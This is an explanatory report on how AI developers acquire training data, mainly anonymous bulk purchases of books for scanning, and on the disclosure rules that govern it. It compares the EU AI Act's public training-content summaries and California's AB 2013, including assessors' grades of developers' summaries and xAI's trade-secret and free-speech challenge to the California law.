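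Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, received an email from a company called 2077AI with a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. It asked him to quote prices and estimate the cost of shipping to China. De Vries and several colleagues who received the same request took it for spam, according to Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*. De Vries sold the company nothing. The email and the list are real, and Washington Monthly (2026) describes 2077AI as an AI lab based in Singapore. However, although the company gave its name, it did not mention AI in the email or answer Sataua's questions, so one can only guess why it wanted the books.

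The other case involves Zoom Books, a Canadian company. A German bookshop reported that since May, Zoom Books had ordered large numbers of seemingly random books from it every night between 3 and 5 a.m., and Swiss television reported that the firm was buying out-of-print books by the pallet. The orders are well attested, but the link to AI is a suspicion, and Zoom Books denies buying for AI companies. It told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, as Sataua relates, that the purchases were part of its regular recycling and trading business. That is plausible, because a reseller whose software searches for underpriced stock would also order at night and buy unrelated books.

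### A tracking device in a parcel

In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace. The seller agreed to hide an Apple AirTag, a $29 tracking device, in one of them. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media supplied the device and tracked it. According to GeekWire, the book flew from California to Milwaukee, spent two weeks in a distribution warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin, and then travelled by truck to an Amazon building in Las Vegas.

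The location puzzled Maiberg at first because the building mainly prints books to order, but the tracking signal came from the north end, where employees on a workers' forum had described a separate operation called VGT3, whose logo is a Tyrannosaurus rex holding a book. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that staff there cut the bindings off large shipments of books and scan the pages. An anonymous employee later described the process in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Workers unpacked the books, and the receiving team reportedly scanned the barcodes to identify the ones Amazon needed and remove duplicates. Others cut off the spines and fed the pages into 20 or more scanners. The loose sheets were then mixed together in a large box.

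The tracker establishes that a book from an anonymous order went to Amazon. Consistent accounts from employees establish fairly well that Amazon scans and destroys books at that site. It is an inference that Amazon does this to train AI. The employee said that staff were at first told the scans were for Kindles, Amazon's e-readers, but did not believe it. GeekWire considers the circumstantial evidence strong, partly because Amazon's older search feature for books uses files that publishers submit and would not require cutting up second-hand copies. It still allows that the project could have another purpose.

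Amazon said only that it buys books commercially to develop and improve what it offers customers, and did not mention AI. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* notes that this statement is consistent with the reporting but does not confirm it.

An Anthropic spokesperson was more specific, telling Sataua that the company buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its data programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. How much this excludes depends on what "rare" means. The journalist Alex Reisner pointed out, in an article quoted by Washington Monthly, that many of the books at issue are technical and academic titles that are rare only because they are out of print. Booksellers told Maiberg that the bulk orders never included books that predate ISBNs, which began in 1970. Anthropic could be buying thousands of obscure monographs from the 1980s without contradicting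 its statement.

### Who knows what along the way

Five parties may handle a book bought this way. 404 Media explains that the marketplaces keep buyers anonymous and have sellers ship to marketplace warehouses, which sort the books and send them on. A freight forwarder, a firm that combines shipments and arranges transport, may handle the next stage. The table shows what the people at each stage would ordinarily know.

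| Link | What they can see | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Bookseller | The title, the price and the marketplace's address | Who is buying, and why |
| Marketplace | The account that ordered and paid | Whether the account belongs to an agent, and what the books are for |
| Freight forwarder or warehouse | The cartons and their next address | What happens to the books after delivery |
| Scanning site | The barcode and the physical book | Who first sold the book, and what the scans are for |
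| Developer's data team | The scanned file and its catalogue entry | Which physical copy the file came from |

Only the developer's purchasing department can connect the first link in the supply chain with the last, and even it may be unable to if it used an agent, because the agent holds the sellers' names. The barcode doesn't help much, since an ISBN identifies an edition, not a copy. If two dealers each supply the same paperback and the scanning site rejects one as a duplicate, the catalogue will show that the developer has the book but not which dealer's copy was scanned. Under Alsup's reasoning, this hardly matters if the developer paid for both copies, but it would matter if one had been stolen from a library.

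The marketplace's invoices would be useful to an auditor because the developer cannot alter them. But the auditor would first have to know which marketplace to ask and what name the developer had used to buy the books.

### Why buyers conceal themselves

The most ordinary reason to buy anonymously is price. A dealer who learns that one of the world's richest companies needs a particular out-of-print manual will probably charge more for it. This explanation is consistent with sellers' reports that the bulk buyers do not haggle, because a buyer that pays the asking price on thousands of books has good reason to stop asking prices from rising.

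Competition matters for books as it does for other training data, and Martínez-Olguín accepted that detailed figures on Anthropic's sources and volumes were commercially sensitive. Rivals may also want the same limited supply of books. Employees at the Las Vegas site wrote that it ran out of books to scan earlier in 2026.

Avoiding publicity is the motive for anonymity with the most direct evidence. Anthropic's planning document shows that the company wanted to keep the project quiet, and ISBNdb's page presented bad headlines as a problem for clients to manage. The bookseller who hid the AirTag also asked for anonymity, for fear of losing business.

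Buying books anonymously in bulk is generally lawful. A customer in a bookshop does not have to give a name or explain what the book is for, and a company that buys through a marketplace or an agent has no general duty to do so either. In the United States, the first-sale doctrine lets the owner of a book resell or destroy it without asking the copyright holder. Whether the owner may scan it varies by country. The Next Web reported that Emily Hudson, a specialist in intellectual property at Oxford, told the BBC that the starting point in Britain is that building a training library and training on it both require the copyright owner's permission. The employee in Las Vegas remembered boxes arriving from London. A complete record of those books would have to include where they were scanned as well as the purchase.

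No audit or regulatory filing revealed any of this buying. Anthropic's purchases became public because authors sued the company over piracy and their lawyers obtained its internal documents. If it had bought its books from the start, there might have been no such lawsuit. Amazon's purchases became public because one bookseller hid a tracker in a parcel, and a buyer can prevent that by searching parcels. Official routes reveal less. The public summaries required by EU law put scanned books in a catch-all category for other sources. A court can order a developer to open its data for inspection only after someone has found grounds to sue.

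## The EU's public summary of training content

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Most of the other paperwork the Act requires for these models stays confidential. The summary is the developer's own disclosure, and it can be truthful without revealing where the developer got a particular book.

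### The legal duty

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires developers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. It should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict because the detail a copyright holder needs is often what the developer wants to keep secret.

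The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mentions more than 430 responses to an initial consultation and later comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers, rightsholders' organisations and academics.

Developers who place a model on the EU market from 2 August 2025, including an open-source model, must publish the summary by the day of release, both on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. For models placed on the market before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Developers of these older models may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps. The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It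 can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model reports only the data it added and names the original model. To learn about the rest of the data, readers have to find the original developer's summary, which may not exist until 2027 if the model was released before August 2025.

### What the form contains

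The first part of the template identifies the developer and the model and describes the data in general terms. For each modality, such as text or images, the developer ticks one of three size ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The developer also lists the types of content, the languages, and the date it last acquired data.

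These ranges are too wide to be very useful. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared the summaries of eleven models in mid-2026 and found that SmolLM3, a small open model, was in the same top range for text as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A million novels, at roughly 130,000 tokens each, would add only 130 billion tokens, a little over 1% of 10 trillion.

The second part covers sources, and the amount of detail varies greatly from one kind of source to another.

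| Section | Source | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Public datasets that anyone can download free | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the others |
| 2.2.1 | Datasets licensed by rightsholders or their representatives | Yes or no, and the modality |
| 2.2.2 | Other private datasets from third parties | Yes or no, the modality, names if publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
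| 2.3 | Material scraped by the developer or on its behalf | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
| 2.4 | Data from users | Yes or no, the modality, and the services that collected it |
| 2.5 | Synthetic data | The modality, the names of models on the market that generated it, and some information about any others |
| 2.6 | Anything else, including scanned paper and human-labelled data | A narrative description |

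In the third part, the developer explains how it removed illegal content and respected opt-outs. EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

Two thresholds determine how many sources a developer has to name. Under section 2.1, a developer has to name a public dataset if it is "large", meaning that after filtering it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same modality that the developer used. A modality can have at most 33 large datasets, since 34 would add up to more than 100%. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The pirated Books3 collection holds perhaps 25 billion, so the developer could use it without naming it. The developer would still have to cover it in a general description of its other public datasets, but the template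 lists copyright-protected content only as an example of what that description could include.

In section 2.3, the developer lists the top 10% of the website domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer scraped 20 million domains, its list would have 2 million entries. The list would almost certainly include a national newspaper but might omit a novelist's own site with two sample chapters. If a rightsholder asks whether a developer scraped an unlisted domain, the Commission recommends that the developer answer, but doing so is voluntary.

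The domain list also leaves out everything a developer takes from Common Crawl. Because Common Crawl is a public dataset, the developer names it in section 2.1 and does not have to name any of the sites in it.

### A million books by four routes

Suppose a developer can get identical text files of a million in-copyright books in four ways. The public summary would depend on which way the developer chose, even though the model would be the same.

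If the developer licenses the books from an aggregator that represents the publishers, it ticks "yes" and "text" in section 2.2.1 and does not have to add anything more. It would tick the same two boxes for a licence covering a single book. A novelist whose publisher signed up with the aggregator cannot tell from the summary whether the developer had a licence from that aggregator or whether the licence covered her book.

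A broker that does not represent the rightsholders might sell the same books as a ready-made dataset. The developer would report this purchase in section 2.2.2. Unless the dataset is publicly known, the developer describes it only in general terms, for example as copyrighted text in English. The developer never has to name the broker. The public would still learn that the developer obtained copyrighted text from someone other than the rightsholders, which is more than it would learn from the licensing tick box.

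If the developer hires a contractor to scrape the books from the web, section 2.3 applies, because the contractor is acting on the developer's behalf. The developer has to name the crawler, give the dates and publish the domain list. A million books amount to several hundred gigabytes of text, so if they all came from one e-book site, that site would almost certainly be near the top of the list, and a rightsholder could check whether it carried her work. If the contractor collected them from thousands of fan sites, many of those sites would probably fall below the cut-off.

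Finally, the developer might buy the books on paper and scan them. The template gives self-digitised media as an example of what belongs in section 2.6, where the developer writes a narrative description. It does not specify how long or detailed the description should be, and it has no field for the number of books, their titles or the sellers, so "digitised books" might be enough.

How much the public learns has little to do with whether the developer acquired the books lawfully. The developer must disclose the most about books it scraped, even if the site welcomes scraping, but only a sentence or two about books it bought from a broker whose rights to them are doubtful.

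This gives developers that don't want to publish a domain list a reason to buy scraped data instead of commissioning it. On a plain reading of the template, buying avoids the list if the broker had already scraped the data for itself and would sell it to anyone, because Section 2.3 covers only material compiled by the developer or on its behalf. If the developer ordered the scrape, calling the result a private dataset should not avoid the list. Other cases are harder to classify, such as when a broker starts scraping after a developer mentions what it would like to buy.

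Two requirements weigh against this reading. Developers must report in good faith, accurately and comprehensively, and they must list a dataset that fits several sections in the most relevant one, which for a package of scraped web pages could be section 2.3. One point supports the reading: the Commission included explicit wording against circumvention in the sections on public datasets and synthetic data, but not in the one on private datasets. Its notice does not discuss scraped data that a broker resells, so this is only an interpretation, which the AI Office or a court could reject.

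### Why the Commission left so much out

The European Commission left these gaps deliberately because, it explains, it had to balance the interests of rightsholders and others against trade secrets. It required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. It wanted to protect commercially sensitive information about data sources and about exactly how developers select and train on data, so developers do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mix their sources. The Commission also considers that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act calls for.

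Another reason the Commission requires so little information about licensed data is that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. This is persuasive for a newspaper that negotiated its own contract, but less so for an author whose publisher signed the agreement, or for a small archive that dealt only with an aggregator and may never have learned who the aggregator's customers were.

The same reasoning cannot justify secrecy about other private datasets, because section 2.2.2 covers data that the developer has not commercially licensed from the rightsholders. The only justification left is business confidentiality, which is a legitimate interest. But the people whose work is in such a dataset have no contract to consult and may have no other way of finding out that it was used. The Commission compromised on a general description of the contents that does not name the dataset. A developer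 could write that the data consists of copyrighted medical textbooks in German without revealing its supplier or the price.

### The first year

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and the French developer Mistral also released new models. All three companies published short descriptions of their training data in their ordinary technical documentation. The European think tank Open Future reviewed these passages in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* and concluded that they did "not remotely resemble the level of detail required" by the template. It also noted that OpenAI's and Google's descriptions largely matched those they had published for earlier models.

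In January 2026, about six months after the template was published, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for completed summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply.

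The search found four summaries, all from smaller developers. Blankvoort and colleagues also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it the legally required summary. Two of the researchers belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third works for Mozilla.

Each document was scored on 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. An entry scored 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and the more important checks carried more weight. The scores produced a transparency grade, which reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which reflects whether readers can find and understand it. One person did the scoring and a second person reviewed it with them. They recorded no disagreements, which is less reassuring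 than agreement between two people scoring separately.

Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, got a B+ for both, and Bria 3.2, an image model from Bria AI, got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness. The Polish project SpeakLeash got a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness for its Bielik model, losing points because it referred readers to research papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft's document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

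The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Outsiders can check an entry only against other public information, so a false but plausible entry could get full marks. The researchers also treated optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteered more information. This makes the grades stricter than the law, so a C does not prove a violation.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued that if small teams could manage the paperwork, well-funded laboratories could too. They presumed that the large developers were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Their argument about effort is probably right, but the small teams also had less to hide. As Maynard points out, the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported no commercial licences and no crawling of their own, so they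 had few suppliers to protect. Bria AI trained only on licensed data and scored 100% for its entry on private sources, although the template let it withhold every licensor's name.

### After enforcement began

The large developers filed their summaries at about the time the AI Office gained the power to fine them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 29 July, although the model had been on the EU market since 23 April. Amazon released Nova 2 Lite in December 2025 and last updated its summary on 27 July, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). These dates suggest that the threat of fines influenced developers more than the duty to publish did.

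The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for early August. The summaries averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. Although the template explicitly requires a list of domains, the lab found no developer that had said which websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl without specifying which release. Each release covers a particular period, and knowing which one a developer used would let others look up the pages it contains.

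The lab also had trouble finding the documents. Nobody keeps an official register of them. The lab found some by accident, and OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation. Some of the wording was also noncommittal. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question.

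The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the lab had found 80 summaries by early December and graded 64 of them. The lab listed another 46 models as needing summaries that it could not find, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. It calls this list preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful. For example, it found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if it is a modest modification of Luna. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published them too.

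The table shows a selection of the December grades.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
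| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The best grades went to developers that are open about their data. A developer can release a model for anyone to download without being open in this way. Microsoft distributes Phi-4 freely on Hugging Face, but its document has the worst grades on the list.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. In section 2.2.1, the template offers only "yes" and "no" for commercial licences, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box marked "Other". It explained that its broad partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content to users or access to non-public material such as archives. A reader cannot tell from this whether OpenAI has paid anyone for a licence to train on their work.

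In section 2.2.2, OpenAI confirmed that it had obtained private datasets of text, images, video and audio from third parties, but it named none of them. It said only that their contents span "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The template calls for the nature of the content, such as whether it is personal or copyrighted, and for its languages where relevant. OpenAI gave neither, although it could have done so without identifying a supplier. It used the same description for GPT-5.5, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI obtained any new datasets in between.

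OpenAI also replaced the list of domains with types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It said the crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015. For GPT-5.5 it had given a starting date of 2018. OpenAI may have acquired older crawls, or the dates may refer to the pages rather than the crawling. If it did acquire older crawls, its account omits an intermediary.

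In section 2.6, which covers other sources, OpenAI wrote that it and its vendors create data, and that it worked with experienced professionals on examples of office work. It did not mention scanned books, but it offered the office work only as an example, so the omission is not a denial. A reader also could not tell from the word "create" whether this model was trained on existing documents that contractors uploaded from their jobs, as in the arrangement with Handshake AI.

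Section 2.6 of Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, has one sentence: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." Someone who has read the court records of Project Panama will recognise the programme that bought and scanned millions of books. Anthropic did not say how many texts there were, where it bought them or whether they were books, so a reader without those records could not tell whether the "portion" was small or large. The section should also cover data commissioned from human experts, but Anthropic did not mention any there, even though the labelling firm Mercor counts it as a customer.

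Anthropic ticked "yes" for commercial licences covering text and images. It also confirmed that it had private datasets from other third parties, which it described only as "covering diverse domains and content types". Its entry on scraped domains lists types of site and adds that top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net" are included, whereas the template's example entry is a full domain name, "example.com". A rightsholder cannot tell from a top-level domain whether a developer scraped their site.

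The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic's entries on private data 0 for clarity, about 27% for completeness and 100% for usefulness. The only usefulness checks that applied tested whether readers can understand the text, and a vague sentence is easy to understand. This weakness in the scoring means the usefulness grades can make a developer's disclosures look better than they are.

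### Amazon, Google and NVIDIA

The AI Accountability Lab rated Amazon's entries on private data well above Anthropic's, giving Amazon full marks for clarity and about 64% for completeness. It criticised Amazon for not listing its large public datasets and for describing its data too generally. In its notes, the lab does not mention the books that Amazon scans in Las Vegas. According to City AM's *Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’*, Amazon has not explicitly confirmed that it trains AI on them.

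Amazon's earlier documentation was even more general. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, listed the model's pre-training data as licensed and proprietary data, open-source datasets and publicly available data "where appropriate". Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave Amazon a score of zero for disclosure of its main licensed sources, although the company had announced a licensing deal with the New York Times that covers the training of its models. That announcement disclosed more about the licence than the EU template would have required, because Amazon would not have had to name the newspaper.

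The AI Accountability Lab objected in August that Google issues a single summary for a broad family of models, even when it trained them in significantly different ways. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models only if their separate summaries would be identical. But most entries are so general that two models with quite different training data could have identical summaries. A publisher cannot find out from a summary of the whole family whether Google used a particular dataset for a particular version of Gemini. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

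In its summary for the Nemotron models, NVIDIA ticked "no" for having commercial licences from rightsholders and "yes" for having private datasets from other third parties. Given those two answers, a journalist or regulator can ask the company specifically what the private datasets contain and what rights the sellers had. The answers don't show that NVIDIA infringed anyone's copyright, since the sellers may have written the material themselves or collected facts that nobody owns. Readers can't make the same comparison for OpenAI's models because OpenAI used the "Other" box.

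### What the AI Office will not check

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. It could, for example, tell a developer to replace a list of site types with actual domain names. Euractiv has reported that the office is investigating compliance. But under Recital 108 of the Act, the office will not assess the data work by work or check whether a developer used particular content. Copyright and data protection law determine whether the developer collected the data lawfully.

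Suppose a novelist suspects that Anthropic's "acquired physical texts" include her out-of-print book. The AI Office could decide that the phrase is too vague, but it would not check whether her book was included. The voluntary procedure for answering rightsholders' questions would not help her either, because it covers internet domains, not scanned paper. The Commission suggests mediation, which depends on Anthropic's cooperation, or the remedies in EU law for enforcing intellectual property rights. Under that law, a court can order a company to reveal where infringing goods came from, but the novelist would first have to bring a case.

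## California's training data law and the trade secret challenge to it

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The law provides no form, but it requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets" and makes no exception for private suppliers. Leading developers have responded without naming any private suppliers. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, has also asked the federal courts to stop California from demanding more.

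### What the law requires

AB 2013 applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. It covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022, and it does not exempt small companies or models whose weights anyone can download (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. The law firm Goodwin warns in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that a company that adapts someone else's model may therefore have to publish documentation too.

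The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, and systems used only to operate aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts national security, military and defence systems that are available only to federal bodies.

All other developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses at least twelve topics. The sixth, as listed in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), is whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets. The EU template has separate questions about licences from rightsholders and datasets from other third parties. In California one "yes" can cover both, so it doesn't show whether anyone paid the people who made the work.

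AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has requested money to do so. Under that law the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but it is unclear how many violations one inadequate summary would count as. Developers post the summaries on their own websites, and no official has to approve them first.

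### What developers published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in about 250 words. xAI (2025) put its disclosure at the end of a document about catastrophic risks. The table compares both disclosures with the twelve topics.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, data accessed through partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Public internet data, data that third parties produce for xAI, data from users or contractors, and internally generated data |
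| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps systems understand language and the world | It supports "maximally truth-seeking" models |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | None listed |
| 5. Intellectual property or public domain | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain | Public domain data, and data xAI has "the necessary rights" to use |
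| 6. Purchased or licensed | No direct answer | Yes, for "certain datasets" |
| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it | Datasets may "incidentally" include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Datasets may "incidentally" include it |
| 9. Cleaning and processing | Yes, to improve performance and accuracy | Yes, to prepare data for the stages of training |
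| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Since March 2023, continuing |
| 11. First use | 2021 | The month training began, for each of eight models |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI describes some of its data as "data that we partner with third parties to access", which does not reveal whether OpenAI paid, or whether the partners owned the data or merely held it. xAI is more direct about purchases, and its wording shows that some suppliers make data to order. It claims the necessary rights "including because" it bought or licensed certain datasets, which implies that it relies on another basis for the rest, presumably fair use for scraped text.

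Some of OpenAI's dates are puzzling. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date can't be right unless OpenAI is counting only the systems the law covers. It also says it began collecting data in about 2018, some five years after the date its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives for the start of crawling.

Anthropic's disclosure is longer. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers it perhaps the best of the three but still thinks it falls short of the law. Anthropic lists among its sources the public web and data "obtained from third-party providers through commercial arrangements". It thus confirms that it pays suppliers, but doesn't name them or say what it buys. It puts the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", which Johnston believes is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation for the data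 collection period, but Johnston found no such period in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. He also couldn't find the dates on which Anthropic first used its datasets.

Johnston also noticed that the books Anthropic bought and scanned were missing. They hardly count as data from a third-party provider, since Anthropic bought printed copies and arranged the scanning itself. Anthropic did allude to them in its EU summary.

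AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* is the least informative about suppliers. It states that Amazon "may train and test on licensed and proprietary datasets", which would be true however many suppliers Amazon had, including none. Amazon says the size of its data ranges from thousands to trillions of data points, depending on the service.

### xAI's argument

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published its disclosure the next day. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company called this disclosure a precaution that revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would find it insufficient.

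xAI's main argument is that AB 2013 violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. xAI therefore has to establish that it has trade secrets in its data, that AB 2013 would make it publish them, and that publishing them amounts to a taking.

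In California, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI claims this protection for the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It argues, for example, that most developers of a legal model would use the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a free legal site, might gain an advantage. It says that if it revealed its sources, rivals would rush to acquire the ones they lacked. As evidence of its efforts at secrecy, it cites confidentiality terms for every employee and time-limited access to datasets.

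xAI then argues that a trade secret consists essentially of the right to keep others out. Publication ends that right permanently, and California offers no payment, so in xAI's view the law takes the property outright. As a fallback, it relies on the balancing test that courts apply to regulations that reduce the value of property. xAI began investing in its data in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and it says that the benefits of disclosure would go mainly to its competitors.

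xAI's First Amendment argument does not depend on trade secrets. The amendment protects people and companies from having to state facts against their will. xAI contends that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and that the law's exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour certain viewpoints. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. xAI adds that the law would fail even a milder test because consumers care about a model's performance, which they can learn from test results. It also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague because a developer cannot tell whether its summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

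### The ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI was entitled to sue, because it had disclosed as little as it could and California would not rule out taking action against it.

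Bernal accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that it used any dataset its competitors lacked, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law* quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can meet this objection without making its secrets public, since courts routinely let parties file such details under seal.

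The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a law that makes a company tell the public something directly usually faces strict scrutiny, but courts are more lenient about commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech because it informs people choosing between products. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. The state would then have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a court can suspend a law only if the challenger is likely to win. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

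xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. In its reply brief, Popular AI reports, it argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied to the appeal that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified any secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, supported a relaxed standard for laws that give consumers accurate information about products.

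At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not ruled as of 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the court's reasoning could undermine other disclosure laws.

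The court could also block only part of the law, as it recently did with California's climate disclosure rules, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. It might similarly let the state ask whether a developer bought data but not demand the sellers' names.

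### What a rival could do with a supplier's name

A supplier's name is valuable to a competitor only if the competitor did not already know of the supplier and can buy from it. Every developer knows about Common Crawl. Aggregators and labelling firms look for customers, so their names are hardly secret either, and some labelling firms announce their customers. A developer that learned a rival uses Mercor would still not know the marking schemes Mercor writes for that rival.

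xAI's argument is much stronger for an obscure supplier. If a developer discovered that a regional hospital group would sell anonymised case notes, a competitor that read the name could telephone the group the same afternoon. It might obtain the same data or drive up the price of the next batch. The developer could protect itself with an exclusive contract, but that would cost more, and the name would still show competitors what it was working on.

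A full data mix would be far more useful to a competitor, because it records the results of expensive experiments. xAI cites its choice of mixture in arguing that its sources are secret, but the twelve topics do not include the proportions in which a developer trains on different data. A competitor could not reliably work out those proportions from dataset sizes either, because AB 2013 lets developers give sizes as ranges and does not ask how many times they train on each dataset. For example, a developer might have 4 trillion tokens of web text and 500 billion of medical text, a ratio of 8 to 1. If it trains on the web text once and the medical text four times, the ratio in training is 2 to 1.

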